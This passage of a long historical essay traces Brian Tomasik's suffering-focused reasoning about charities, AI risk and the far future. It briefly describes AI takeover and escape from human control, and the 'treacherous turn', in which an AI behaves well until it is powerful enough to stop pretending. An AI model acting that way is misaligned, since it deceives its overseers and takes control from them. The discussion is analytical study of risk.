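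| Animal Ethics | 40 | −40 to 120 | 72% |
| MIRI | 35 | −265 to 335 | 55% |
| Humane Slaughter Association | 20 | −30 to 70 | 68% |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 10 | −90 to 110 | 55% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 0 | −300 to 300 | 50% |

By these figures, the institute and Animal Ethics are equally likely to do good. The institute scores five times higher because Tomasik expected its effects, good or bad, to be five times larger. The table gives no reason to prefer the institute to a donor who does not simply maximize expected value. The Humane Slaughter Association, which makes slaughter less painful, looks nearly as safe as either.

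Tomasik estimated that MIRI's work had about a 62 per cent chance of being good by negative utilitarian standards and a 38 per cent chance of being bad. The figure in the table is lower, at 55 per cent, perhaps because he had reduced MIRI's score when it came to need money less, which does not affect whether its research is beneficial. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the expected benefit is less than a quarter of what it would be if the work were certain to be good. He still thought this substantial because so much depended on MIRI's subject.

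Tomasik had helped to found the institute he ranked first. He said the scores mostly reflected whether a group shared his values and had chosen the right direction, and depended less on how well it was run. The Effective Altruism Foundation also recommended itself first in 2018, explaining that no other organization was dedicated to reducing s-risks and that it had struggled to find projects that would reliably do so. This is a fair argument for more research, but it gave outsiders little evidence that the research was succeeding.

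Michael Dickens, an effective altruist from outside the group, spent about 100 hours comparing causes and charities in 2015 and finished in September. He cared about animals and sentient simulations as much as Tomasik did, but he also valued happiness and expected humanity's future to be good on balance. He reviewed the Foundational Research Institute and Animal Ethics, but his three finalists were MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators and Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising project of the Swiss group that directed donations to the other two. He ranked Raising for Effective Giving first.

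Dickens thought MIRI made the strongest case for an extraordinarily large impact. He was confident that human survival is good, so he did not share Tomasik's main doubt about MIRI. But he agreed with the suffering-focused institute that research on cooperation between agents with different goals might be more valuable than research on giving an AI human values. Cooperation research seemed to him less likely to lead to a future that is terrible for animals.

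### How Tomasik came to take AI seriously

In the autumn of 2005 a friend recommended that Tomasik read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that computers will surpass human intelligence. Tomasik found it astonishing and assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. The next year Tomasik discovered Bostrom and Yudkowsky and began to follow the Singularity Institute, though its name embarrassed him.

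He switched his degree to computer science in 2007, which at first made him more sceptical, because machine learning looked to him like statistics with a more exciting name. Then he studied cognitive science and learned that the brain also consists of many fairly simple processes. By about 2009 he thought that researchers might build a general intelligence by combining enough narrow programs. He later put the chance of human-level AI within 300 years at about 75 per cent, barring a major disaster.

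Tomasik therefore developed his belief that AI was possible while he was working out his case for wild animals. He recorded this history only in 2014, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2014), which was first published on 14 May and became the institute's main early text on AI. The essay left open whether a controlled or an uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. Tomasik wrote that he had found no detailed analysis of how people who care most about preventing suffering should approach the subject. He kept adding to the essay until at least 2016, so some of the arguments that follow may not have been in the first version.

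### Would an uncontrolled AI end suffering?

Tomasik also argued in his essay on space colonization that an AI that escaped human control might kill all life on Earth without ending suffering, since its own robots and simulations might suffer. He expected such an AI to have less empathy than people because it would not have evolved to care for its young.

A robot that finds its way around and avoids danger might feel something like fear or stress if its algorithms resemble those of animals. Tomasik cited a 2002 argument by Alvarado and colleagues that emotion may be central to intelligence. He thought the robots might be distressed at failing in their task even if the AI switched off their physical pain to make them better fighters.

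He tried to compare the two kinds of future with scores that he called made-up, in arbitrary units. A negative number stands for suffering.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme or bizarre projects | −10 | – |
| Ways to create more physics, such as new universes | −100 | −70 |
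| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Simulations of nature | – | −3 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | – | −0.2 |
| New ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

People might design more humane subroutines, but they might also need more of them, because human values are more complicated than making paperclips. A finished paperclip needs no further computation, while a simulated person who is meant to enjoy life needs it continually. Simulations that people value for their own sake get the largest score on the human side. Tomasik did not expect most of them to contain intense suffering, but he feared that people would run so many that the bad ones would add up.

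Real and simulated nature together make up 3.2 of the 278 points of suffering in the human future, or just over one per cent. In 2009 his greatest fear had been that humanity would spread wildlife through the universe.

The uncontrolled AI has a slightly better total, but the human-inspired AI would have the better one if valued simulations scored −80 instead of −100. Tomasik wrote later in the essay that a first guess might favour human-inspired AI, so he may have changed some scores without updating that sentence, or the reverse. The gap between the totals is too small to show which future would be better. He wrote that the analysis had "huge error bars" and that considerations he had not mentioned might outweigh everything in it.

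An uncontrolled AI might also cause much less suffering than these scores suggest. Once its factories were running, simple machines could do most of the work, without hunger, predators or conflict. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in 2016 that a superintelligence might be more efficient without consciousness, since people mostly need conscious attention for tasks that are new to them. Tomasik had some sympathy with this, but thought the AI would still devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and to preparing for aliens.

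An AI also could not simulate everything in detail. Simulating a physical process exactly seems to take more matter and energy than the process itself, so even an AI with billions of planets could exactly simulate only billions of worlds. Tomasik expected it to use simplified models and add detail only where something interested it. If it were interested in living cells and brains, its simplified model of a planet might still include suffering animals.

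Human control might also fail to help because of what the people in control want. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), a paper from the institute, describes three cases. The AI might share people's indifference to animals and unfamiliar digital minds. Its builders might want to punish their enemies. Or the AI might aim to create as much happiness as possible. It would then be about as reckless as a paperclip maximizer, and would not prevent the suffering it caused because the resources needed to do so could produce more happiness elsewhere.

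### Why AI safety differs from preventing other disasters

If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody from Earth would colonize space. Tomasik expected colonization to increase suffering, so he had reason to be wary of work that prevents such disasters. But an AI that killed everyone would probably colonize space itself, because almost any goal would give it a reason to build supercomputers elsewhere. Even an AI whose only goal was to stimulate its own reward signal might expand to protect itself from aliens.

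By his scores, the total is about zero if nobody colonizes space, leaving aliens aside, so preventing a pandemic that would have ended humanity changes it from 0 to −228. Preventing an AI takeover changes it from −210 to −228, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Work on AI safety is therefore a risk worth considering for someone who wants to reduce suffering, whereas preventing extinction by disease looks clearly bad. For the same reason, he preferred MIRI's work on AI systems capable of colonizing space to work on autonomous weapons and other machines that might do local damage.

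This argument shows that AI safety probably does little harm, but not that it does good. Tomasik's case for its benefits relied mainly on cooperation. He thought safer development would leave time for people with different values to reach agreements, and that suffering reducers who took part in the field could bring up subjects its experts ignored, such as suffering subroutines. They could also encourage designs that do less damage if control fails. He gave the example of an AI built to minimize something, such as cancer, which would aim for less of the universe to exist, while an AI built to maximize something would aim for more. If the first escaped control, Tomasik thought the score for creating more physics might change from −100 to about +50, which would raise the total for uncontrolled AI from −210 to −60.

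He was more confident about whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He thought emulations would probably have human goals and want to colonize space however carefully they were developed, so careless development would not give suffering reducers the chance of an AI that stays on Earth or shrinks the universe. A hurried race to build emulations would only reduce altruists' influence. He concluded that making the transition to emulations safer was a good bet for people with almost any values.

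Concern for digital minds might conflict with keeping them under control. Tomasik reports that Althaus worried that people who sympathized too much with machines would be less afraid of an AI takeover, even one that was bad for everyone. Tomasik thought people would refuse to let machines wipe them out, however sentient they believed the machines to be. His example was Hitler, who everyone agrees was sentient. He expected sympathy to make it easier to cooperate with machines, especially if the machines gradually came to own more of the economy.

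Tomasik was also less sure than MIRI that an uncontrolled AI was the likely result. He had once thought a paperclip maximizer the most probable outcome, but came to believe that developers could teach AI systems human values while the systems were still simple, much as parents teach small children. If this worked, the developers' values would matter a great deal, and he thought builders outside the military might show more concern for weak, animal-like creatures. The main difficulty was what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Tomasik considered having several AIs watch one another but had little hope for this, partly because he doubted the first developers would pay for it.

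### An AI that is almost right

Tomasik's strongest argument against AI safety is that partial success could cause suffering. Suppose designers want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, and the AI simplifies the simulations to save computing power. The simulated people might have mental disorders or go mad in an alien environment. Designers who still controlled the AI could notice and correct this, but if they had lost control, the suffering would continue on an enormous scale.

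An AI with random goals would almost never cause astronomical suffering, because the things it made, such as paperclips, would be nothing like people. An AI under full human control would rarely cause it either. Tomasik therefore thought the danger might be greatest if safety research was good enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not good enough to keep people in charge. He later wrote an essay on the subject, "Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence".

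A small chance of such an outcome can outweigh a larger chance of success. Suppose an uncontrolled AI causes 200 units of suffering and an almost-right one causes 2,000. A research programme raises the chance of success by five percentage points and the chance of the almost-right outcome by one, both at the expense of the uncontrolled outcome. The extra almost-right outcomes add 18 expected units of suffering. Even if a successful AI caused no suffering, the extra successes would remove only 10. The programme would have to raise the chance of success by at least nine points to break even.

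The same reasoning can favour safety research if the world is already close to building an almost-right AI, because further research then mostly turns near misses into successes. With the same numbers, moving one percentage point from near miss to success prevents 20 units. Whether more safety research reduces suffering may therefore depend on how much others have already done and on whether the extra work makes control more reliable or only makes the AI's goals more human.

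This helps explain why the Swiss group could worry about human-like AI and still recommend MIRI. The Effective Altruism Foundation thought MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, was the approach most likely to provide safeguards against the very worst outcomes. Sotala and Gloor (2017) also argued, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, that a superintelligent AI could either cause risks of astronomical suffering or help prevent them.

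Tomasik was less convinced by MIRI's methods than by its subject. He doubted that anyone could prove a whole AI safe, and would have put more resources into approximate solutions. He also thought that an AI designed on mathematical principles had a better best case and a worse worst case than one modelled on the brain. Bostrom strongly preferred the mathematical kind, partly because its goals should be easier to preserve. Tomasik cared less about preserving goals than about avoiding terrible outcomes, and did not think the choice was obvious. He still thought that MIRI's kind of research was important for someone to do and might be underfunded within the field.

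### Doubts about urgency

Tomasik had leaned toward Yudkowsky's picture of a single program that quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. After a friend pointed out in early 2014 how much computing power a human-level mind would need, he came to expect slower progress spread across society, with no small group of developers deciding the outcome. On this view, laws, institutions and public attitudes would have more influence over AI, and people without technical training would have more to do.

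Tomasik also expected the public to take up the subject eventually, which would make an early researcher's contribution less valuable than if nobody else were going to help. This happened sooner than he expected. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and in February 2015 Tomasik wrote that almost every major news outlet had covered the risks of AI.

In November 2015 Tomasik added a more serious doubt. He was coming to believe that AI would develop slowly over the coming century and would resemble the internet more than a single agent with goals, so work on artificial general intelligence might matter somewhat less than he had thought. He still saw reasons to continue: some theoretical research would be useful whenever AI arrived, an early start would help make safety part of the field, and he might be wrong about the pace. But he wrote that his new view cast doubt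 on the rule that "directly shaping AGI dominates all other considerations".

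## Doubts about giving the far future priority, 2013–2015

Tomasik first accepted in 2005 that altruists should put the far future ahead of the present. He re-examined this belief before he began to doubt a less basic one, that AI outweighs every other consideration. In *Should altruists focus on reducing short-term or far-future suffering?*, Tomasik (2015) collected arguments on both sides and described how he divided his own money and time. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates the essay to 6 February 2015, but the copy on Tomasik's website has no date, so parts of it may be later.

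Tomasik used the Humane Slaughter Association, which could help millions of animals in the coming decades, as his example of near-term work, and his own Foundational Research Institute as his example of work on the far future. He left out work to prevent human extinction, which he feared would increase suffering, and considered only attempts to make the future more humane if humanity survives.

### The calculation

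Each charity has effects now and effects on the far future. Tomasik credited the near-term charity with helping at most billions of animals now, and assumed that the far-future charity helps none. For the far future he assumed at least 10^38 beings over 10^10 years, which is the scale of Bostrom's estimate. He multiplied this by a small number, here called m, to allow for everything that might stop a charity from making a difference so far ahead. Finally, he supposed that the far-future charity is 1 per cent better at improving the future. With a billion animals, the two totals are:

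Near-term charity = 10^9 + m × 10^48

Far-future charity = 1.01 × m × 10^48

The far-future charity's advantage is 1 per cent of m × 10^48, or m × 10^46. This is larger than 10^9 if m is larger than 10^-37.

Tomasik had several reasons for making m small. There may be no far future, or it may contain few beings that can feel. Competition or chance may undo whatever people do now, and later generations may prevent most of the avoidable suffering without help. It is also hard to know which changes would be improvements. But even if a charity had to overcome 37 separate obstacles, with a one-in-ten chance of getting past each, m would only just fall to the threshold of 10^-37.

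The formula adds numbers of animals to years of life, which are different units, but correcting this favors the far-future charity. If humane slaughter spares each animal ten minutes of pain, it spares a billion animals about 19,000 years of pain in total, and the threshold drops to about 2 × 10^-42.

| Value of m | Near-term charity | Far-future charity | Share of the near-term charity's total that comes from its effects on the future |
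|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-40 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.01 × 10^8 | 9% |
| 10^-37 | 1.01 × 10^11 | 1.01 × 10^11 | 99% |
| 10^-30 | about 10^18 | 1.01 × 10^18 | almost 100% |

The far-future charity does at most 1 per cent more good than the other, however large m is. The calculation shows that effects on the future should decide between the two charities, but not that one is vastly better. The result also depends entirely on which charity has the 1 per cent advantage, because if the near-term charity had it, that charity would do more good at every value of m.

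Tomasik thought a far-future charity probably has an advantage over a near-term one because it is trying to improve the future. He quoted a commenter, steven0461, who thought it would be a "major coincidence" if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make the world safe from AI. But there are many more near-term charities, so one of them may happen to affect the future better, though a donor would still have to work out which one.

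Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill later stated the general claim more carefully in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They hold that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. A charity for humane slaughter could be one of these options if its side effects on the far future were good enough.

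Tomasik also assumed that people should act on expected value, and noted that most people would not accept everything this implies. By this reasoning, if there is any chance that future people will create infinite suffering, the slightest reduction in that chance outweighs everything else.

### One long calculation or several short ones

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to settling such questions with a single calculation. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he described two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. A cluster thinker considers several perspectives, such as a cost estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight given to any uncertain one.

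Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. His sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccination twice, then cuts the estimate for space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent. That leaves a quarter of the first estimate and one 8,000th of the second. The adjustments shift the comparison by a factor of only 2,000, so space research still comes out ahead if its estimate started out billions of times larger.

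If an uncertain argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if the figure were 10. Karnofsky's reason was that a very large number in a speculative calculation is often a sign of a mistake. If one part of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of 10^10, its designers would suspect a coding error. He also imagined a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height. The person should distrust the argument however great the promised benefit, because the same impaired judgement produced both the argument and the estimate of the benefit.

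GiveWell (2011) had already criticised any method that relies only on rough estimates of expected value and gives no preference to better-grounded ones. It recommended a Bayesian adjustment, which combines an estimate with prior expectations. Suppose charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation gives one charity 10 units, with a typical error of 10. If the charities' effects and the errors in the estimates are both normally distributed, the best estimate is about 1.09. If the calculation gives 1,000 units with a typical error of 1,000, the best estimate falls to about 1.001. But under a normal distribution, a charity 1,000 times better than average is practically impossible. If such charities are merely rare, a large estimate should get more weight.

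Tomasik thought that if the argument for the far future was wrong, it was most likely wrong at this level. New considerations had reversed his conclusions "over and over". Robots that followed simple rules had often navigated better than robots that made elaborate calculations, and he thought ordinary people's rules of thumb might likewise beat long chains of logic. His main answer was to avoid rash action and study the questions further, with common sense as a "guard rail", which suited an institute that did research and ran no campaigns.

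He also pointed out that cluster thinking only prevents 10^38 from settling the question by itself, and does not automatically favour the present. He listed rough considerations on each side. Most people who wanted to influence the far future were under 40 and enjoyed the subject, so they might be naive or biased. But most people neglect the far future, so good opportunities may remain. Karnofsky himself thought that sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas. He had at first resisted far-future altruists' views about which catastrophes to worry about, but later decided that they had researched the question more thoroughly than he had thought.

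### Peter Hurford's doubts about unproven causes

Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), who had questioned outreach for wild animals on the Felicifia forum, agreed that the far future matters most "by far". He thought people could influence it, but not reliably. So he said in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* (Wildeford, 2013) that he would go back to giving to GiveWell's top charities, except when a donation elsewhere would teach him something about impact.

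Hurford argued that estimates often go wrong even where people can check them. One calculation put the cost of a year of healthy life from treating intestinal worms at $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43. A family literacy programme that sounded obviously useful turned out to have no effect. Hurford expected guesses about the far future to be worse, because nobody finds out whether they were right. Such guesses also tend to involve many steps, and a plan with ten independent steps that each work 90 per cent of the time succeeds only 35 per cent of the time.

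He compared speculative causes to a $2 lottery ticket with an unknown chance, between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10, of winning $100. The expected prize is between 67 cents and $10, so the ticket could be a bargain or a waste of money.

Tomasik replied that guesses are still useful. Someone whose intuition is right 50.0000000001 per cent of the time makes two more right guesses than wrong ones in every trillion. If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, relying on such guesses raises the threshold for m from 10^-37 to about 5 × 10^-26, and m could still plausibly be larger than that.

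The reply answers Hurford's examples, because even a millionfold error hardly matters when the margin is this large. But it holds only if guesses are right more often than wrong. To detect an edge of two in a trillion, someone would need the results of more than 10^23 earlier guesses, and hardly any results exist for guesses about the far future. Hurford's ticket would also be a better comparison if it were as likely to lose the buyer $100 as to win it.

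Hurford made an exception for spending that produces knowledge, which could cover an institute that studies how to reduce future suffering. He warned donors to make sure they could really learn something from such projects, and thought few donors could judge this for large research efforts. His priorities later changed. A reader commenting on *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* noted that he went on to run IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and asked when he became more supportive of work on existential risk.

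### Are people today in such a special position?

If 10^38 beings will live in the future and the few people now thinking about AI can affect all of them, those few hold a position that almost no one else who ever lives will hold. Anthropic reasoning is about what people should infer from their own place among all observers, and some versions of it imply that a person who seems to hold such a position probably does not.

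The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that makes this precise, under which the chance of being able to affect N beings is about 1 in N. The expected number affected is then about N × 1/N, or 1, whatever N is. A larger future is therefore no more important than a smaller one, and the figure of 10^38 cancels out of Tomasik's calculation. Tomasik considered this the strongest objection that still relies on expected value.

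He answered that the penalty might be the wrong rule. Common sense suggests that people live early in the history of a civilization that may spread through space. If there is even one chance in a billion that this is right and the penalty does not apply, the expected number of beings affected is 10^29. He found it hard to believe that the probability was as low as about 10^-30, the level needed to stop the far future from dominating. He admitted that this reply is itself a bet on a small chance of an enormous payoff, so it will not persuade anyone who adopted the penalty to avoid such bets.

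In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky described another problem with extreme penalties. If someone gives a claim a low enough probability because of the number of lives involved, no amount of evidence can change their mind. Suppose a stranger says he can save an unimaginable number of lives, and proves his powers by making a giant figure appear in the sky. That person would still have to call him a fraud.

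Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) develops a related argument from ideas he had in 2013 and 2014. He called the argument perhaps the strongest concrete reason to think that near-term help matters much more than people assume. A future civilization might run many simulations of the present era, containing people who cannot tell that they are simulated. When an altruist decides to help animals, all the simulated copies of that altruist make the same decision and help the animals around them, but the copies may have no far future to influence.

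For illustration, suppose that one-billionth of the 10^48 years of future life goes to simulating the present century, with ten billion people in each simulation. That is enough for 10^27 simulations. If the altruist's copy in each one helps a billion animals that can feel, the choice to help now reaches 10^36 animals. The far-future charity then needs m to be larger than 10^-10 rather than 10^-37. A future with more computing power could contain more copies, so a large future raises the importance of both choices. But nobody knows whether anyone will run such simulations, or whether they would simulate animals in enough detail for the animals to suffer.

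### Side effects of every charity

In "Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness", Tomasik disputed claims that work on the far future is 10^30 times as important as work on the present. He argued that charities can affect the far future without aiming to, and that if everything people do has some influence on it, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for one charity's total effect to be 10^30 times smaller than another's. *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, a reading list for effective altruists, dates the piece to 5 January 2014, with an update in 2017.

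In one of his examples, one charity does 1,000 units of good on its main measure and another does 1. Their other effects are 10, 40 and −20 for the first, and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for the second. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the first charity is about 147 times as good as the second, rather than 1,000 times. People also move between causes, so if 5 per cent of a charity's recruits later move to a more important cause, recruiting for the charity is worth at least about 5 per cent as much as recruiting for that cause directly, unless other effects offset this. He expected most serious charities to differ in value by a factor of no more than tens or hundreds.

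He had also changed his mind about the Singularity Institute. When he asked its staff about their work in 2008, they described research in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science that seemed no more important than good academic work, so he concluded that the institute might not matter much. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) concluded instead that the academic work mattered more than he had realised.

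Humane slaughter might also have useful side effects. Tomasik guessed that about 90 per cent of people would not find the Humane Slaughter Association's reforms radical, and thought the reforms might be a first step towards concern for all sentient beings. But this is again a benefit to the future, so such flow-through effects make near-term charities more competitive without making the present more important.

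They are also as likely to be harmful as helpful if nobody knows their direction. Tomasik was writing about the estimates someone would reach after years of study, and he expected these to move away from zero in one direction or the other. He accepted that a donor who has to choose today between a charity with an expected value of 1,000 and one with an expected value of zero should strongly prefer the first, even if study would show that the second has some effect.

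### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

In the autumn of 2005 a friend told Tomasik that utilitarianism could not work because every action has a million consequences. Tomasik answered that the unknown consequences cancel out. Safer seat belts, he said, prevent injuries, and their distant effects are as likely to be good as bad.

In his 2013 essay, Tomasik imagined arguing with his younger self. People saved by seat belts go on to eat over a thousand chickens and about ten times as many fish in their lifetimes, so perhaps seat belts do harm. But safer cars encourage driving, which leads to more parking lots, and these prevent many wild animals from living short, painful lives. More driving also warms the climate, which may make countries less cooperative and the far future worse. Each time the younger Tomasik assumes that everything else cancels out, another large effect changes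 the answer.

This is a problem for Hurford's advice as well as for Tomasik's. Someone who gives to malaria prevention because trials show that it saves lives knows one effect well and ignores the rest. Yet the dialogue does not show that anyone can do better. If a donor has no idea whether either charity will improve the distant future, those effects give no reason to prefer one to the other, and the donor should choose the one that helps animals more today. The Humane Slaughter Association is a good choice on this view, because it can make deaths less painful without greatly changing how many people or animals exist, unless kinder slaughter makes people eat more meat.

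Tomasik preferred causes that look good in many different futures, such as cooperation between countries, better institutions and careful moral thought. He imagined an effective altruist in 1800 who knew nothing of modern physics, economics or computing. This person would almost certainly have failed to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would be useful. Tomasik based his advice on expected value, not just caution. He thought most specific projects had an expected value close to zero because they were about as likely to do harm as good, and that people could do better by preparing others to make wiser choices.

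He also tried to estimate the effect of considerations that nobody has thought of yet. In his example, a boy called Andrew learns several facts about donating blood, and each one changes how good donating seems to him.

| What Andrew learns or comes to believe | Change |
|---|---|
| Donated blood saves lives | +3 |
| Human lives damage nature | −5 |
| Human activity kills individual animals | −2 |
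| Human activity prevents suffering in the wild | +10 |
| Donating takes time | −1 |

The average change is +1, which suggests that the next discovery will also favour donating, but only very weakly because the standard error is 2.6. With 100 similar discoveries, the standard error would be about 0.6. Magnus Vinding objected that the discoveries depend on one another in complicated ways and that a person's whole worldview could change, which would make the past a poor guide to future discoveries. Tomasik saw part of this problem too, noting that a new insight often has to reverse several old ones and so may be larger than any of them.

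Suffering-focused writers still disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts that people are clueless about the long run. He argues that even those who believe we are clueless can work to reduce suffering, either by following moral views that do not depend on distant consequences or by acting on virtues.

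### Money for AI, but not for insects

In the essay Tomasik still thought influencing the development of AI might be among the most important things altruists could do, but he considered it much less urgent than he had until late 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set off what Tomasik called an "explosion of interest", and in January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology. Tomasik thought this might be more than all the donations MIRI had received in the previous decade.

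In mid-2014 Tomasik guessed that about $1 million a year went to research on how to control advanced AI. He warned that returns always look high before large funders arrive. If each doubling of a field's budget does about the same amount of good, one more dollar does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. Spread over three years, Musk's gift would have raised the total from about $1 million to more than $4 million a year, and a further dollar would have done less than a quarter as much good. In late 2017 Tomasik added that his expectation that AI safety would become an established field seemed to have largely come true.

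Tomasik acknowledged that early work may have been valuable because it attracted the later money. That reason applies much less to donations made after the money arrived. Musk's gift was meant to keep AI beneficial to people, and it did not pay for research on suffering subroutines or on which kinds of AI would cause the least suffering. The new money therefore weakened the case for giving to AI safety in general more than the case for giving to Tomasik's institute.

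He was also less worried that nobody would study digital suffering, since he had found a literature on it and expected other researchers to take up suffering subroutines before anyone could build them in astronomical numbers. He thought that wild animals' suffering from natural causes, insect suffering, and the arguments for negative utilitarianism still received too little attention. Philosophers and scientists would study physics or consciousness anyway out of interest, but these three subjects require people to accept an unusual moral claim, so he thought it more important for altruists to work on them.

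This brought him back towards values spreading, which Christiano had persuaded him in 2013 to treat with caution. That caution applies more to recruiting negative utilitarians than to telling people that insects may suffer.

### Forty per cent for the present

Tomasik concluded that the case for far-future work was "somewhat stronger" from a cool-headed point of view, but not decisive. He still felt he needed to give at least about 40 per cent of his resources to near-term efforts such as humane slaughter.

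He did not calculate this figure. He described himself as having two sets of goals, one based on expected-value reasoning about the far future and the other on a need to prevent torture-level suffering now. He had once thought it irrational to divide donations, because one cause is usually better and should get all the money, but he now thought it rational for someone with more than one goal. Yudkowsky, who had called it selfish to help others for the sake of one's own feelings, had also suggested paying separately for what feels good and what does the most good.

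Tomasik had reasons besides his feelings for supporting near-term work. He thought that unease about a strange-sounding gamble might be a sign of faulty reasoning, and that concrete projects could keep long-term research from turning into intellectual entertainment. He also feared that if he stopped responding to animals in agony, he might drift towards a moral view that had little to do with compassion. He would rather admit that he valued near-term help for its own sake than persuade himself that it also came out best in the calculation.

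He later scored the institute at 200 and the Humane Slaughter Association at 20. If the scores apply to each dollar, the compromise of giving 60 per cent to the institute and 40 per cent to the association prevents 36 per cent less suffering in expectation than giving everything to the institute. Someone who cared only about the expected total would not split the money this way.

The near-term share could go to causes other than wild animals, and his main example was the slaughter of farmed animals. He was comfortable supporting only two animal charities, the Humane Slaughter Association and Animal Ethics, because of his long-standing worry about wilderness and his doubt that vegetarianism reduces animal suffering overall. He placed Animal Ethics between the near term and the far future. It promoted ideas about wild animals that could matter greatly later, but like his own institute, it had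 not achieved any concrete policy change.

Tomasik's shift was therefore incomplete, both in how he used his resources and in what he thought needed attention. His work also did not match his confidence in the argument for giving the far future priority. He had given mostly to animal charities when he was more confident in it, and by 2015, when he was spending most of his effort on the far future, he found the question "far less obvious" than he once had.

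## Wild-animal work and AI work after 2015

In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss group to which Mannino, Gloor and Althaus belonged, took up both causes. Its research institute published the case for putting AI first, and the foundation started a small research project on wild animals. That project soon became independent, and the two lines of work have since had separate staff and methods. People continued to argue about which cause mattered more. Some moved from animal work to AI work, and one head of an AI organization partly returned to animal work.

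### The case for reducing s-risks

In September 2016 David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the institute's main idea in an essay for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. They defined s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the expected future suffering that people might affect. The suffering of wild animals on Earth may be too small to count under this definition. If future computers use billions of times as much energy as life on Earth does, wild-animal suffering might qualify only if wildlife spreads to other planets or into simulations.

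A future can contain an s-risk and still look very good overall. In one example, an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, so the event would barely change a classical utilitarian's assessment of that future, but it creates over a quadrillion unhappy beings for every person alive today.

Althaus and Gloor expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, mostly because of a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of happiness. Some prominent effective altruists had privately told them to expect a million times as much happiness as suffering, but Althaus and Gloor thought nobody had enough evidence for such a figure. Even a 1 per cent chance that the future contains as much suffering as happiness would lower the expected ratio from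 a million to about 100.

They compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for all the possible futures. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness the buyer thinks is needed to make up for a unit of suffering. If the expected ratio is 100 units of happiness to one of suffering, someone who would accept 50 should buy the tickets, and someone who would insist on 1,000 should not. The second person would do better to reduce the number of tickets that lead to terrible futures.

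They also argued that people underestimate the chance of a terrible future because it could come about in many ways. If ten independent scenarios each have a 5 per cent chance, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one happens. But their scenarios are not independent, since most involve colonizing space. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that anyone colonizes space, the chance that at least one of those scenarios happens cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many there are.

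Althaus and Gloor used evolution as their historical precedent, because it has no concern for welfare and produced wild-animal suffering. They expected an AI without such concern to create suffering minds for even a slight gain. Tomasik's 2009 essay had treated wild-animal suffering as the cause to work on, whereas Althaus and Gloor used it as evidence about AI. This evidence is weak because evolution is the only such precedent and, as they acknowledged, it also produced happy minds.

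Finally, they thought that avoiding the worst futures might be easier than creating a utopia, which requires almost everything to go right. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* is more cautious. It says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so their probability can be reduced by less, and it leaves open whether they are easier to prevent than other long-term disasters. It lists the spread of wildlife through the universe as one possible cause, alongside detailed simulations of evolution, exploited digital workers, and malevolent or vengeful agents with powerful technology.

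### What the AI researchers do now

In March 2020 the Foundational Research Institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said the old name was "confusing and grandiose" for a small group. It had moved to London, made Jesse Clifton its research director and published an agenda on conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems. It left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism for near-term causes, but kept it in the tagline and mission statement.

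By 2025 much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work was on language models. The priority in its *2025 Plans* was working with AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers, because many promising safeguards would depend on them.

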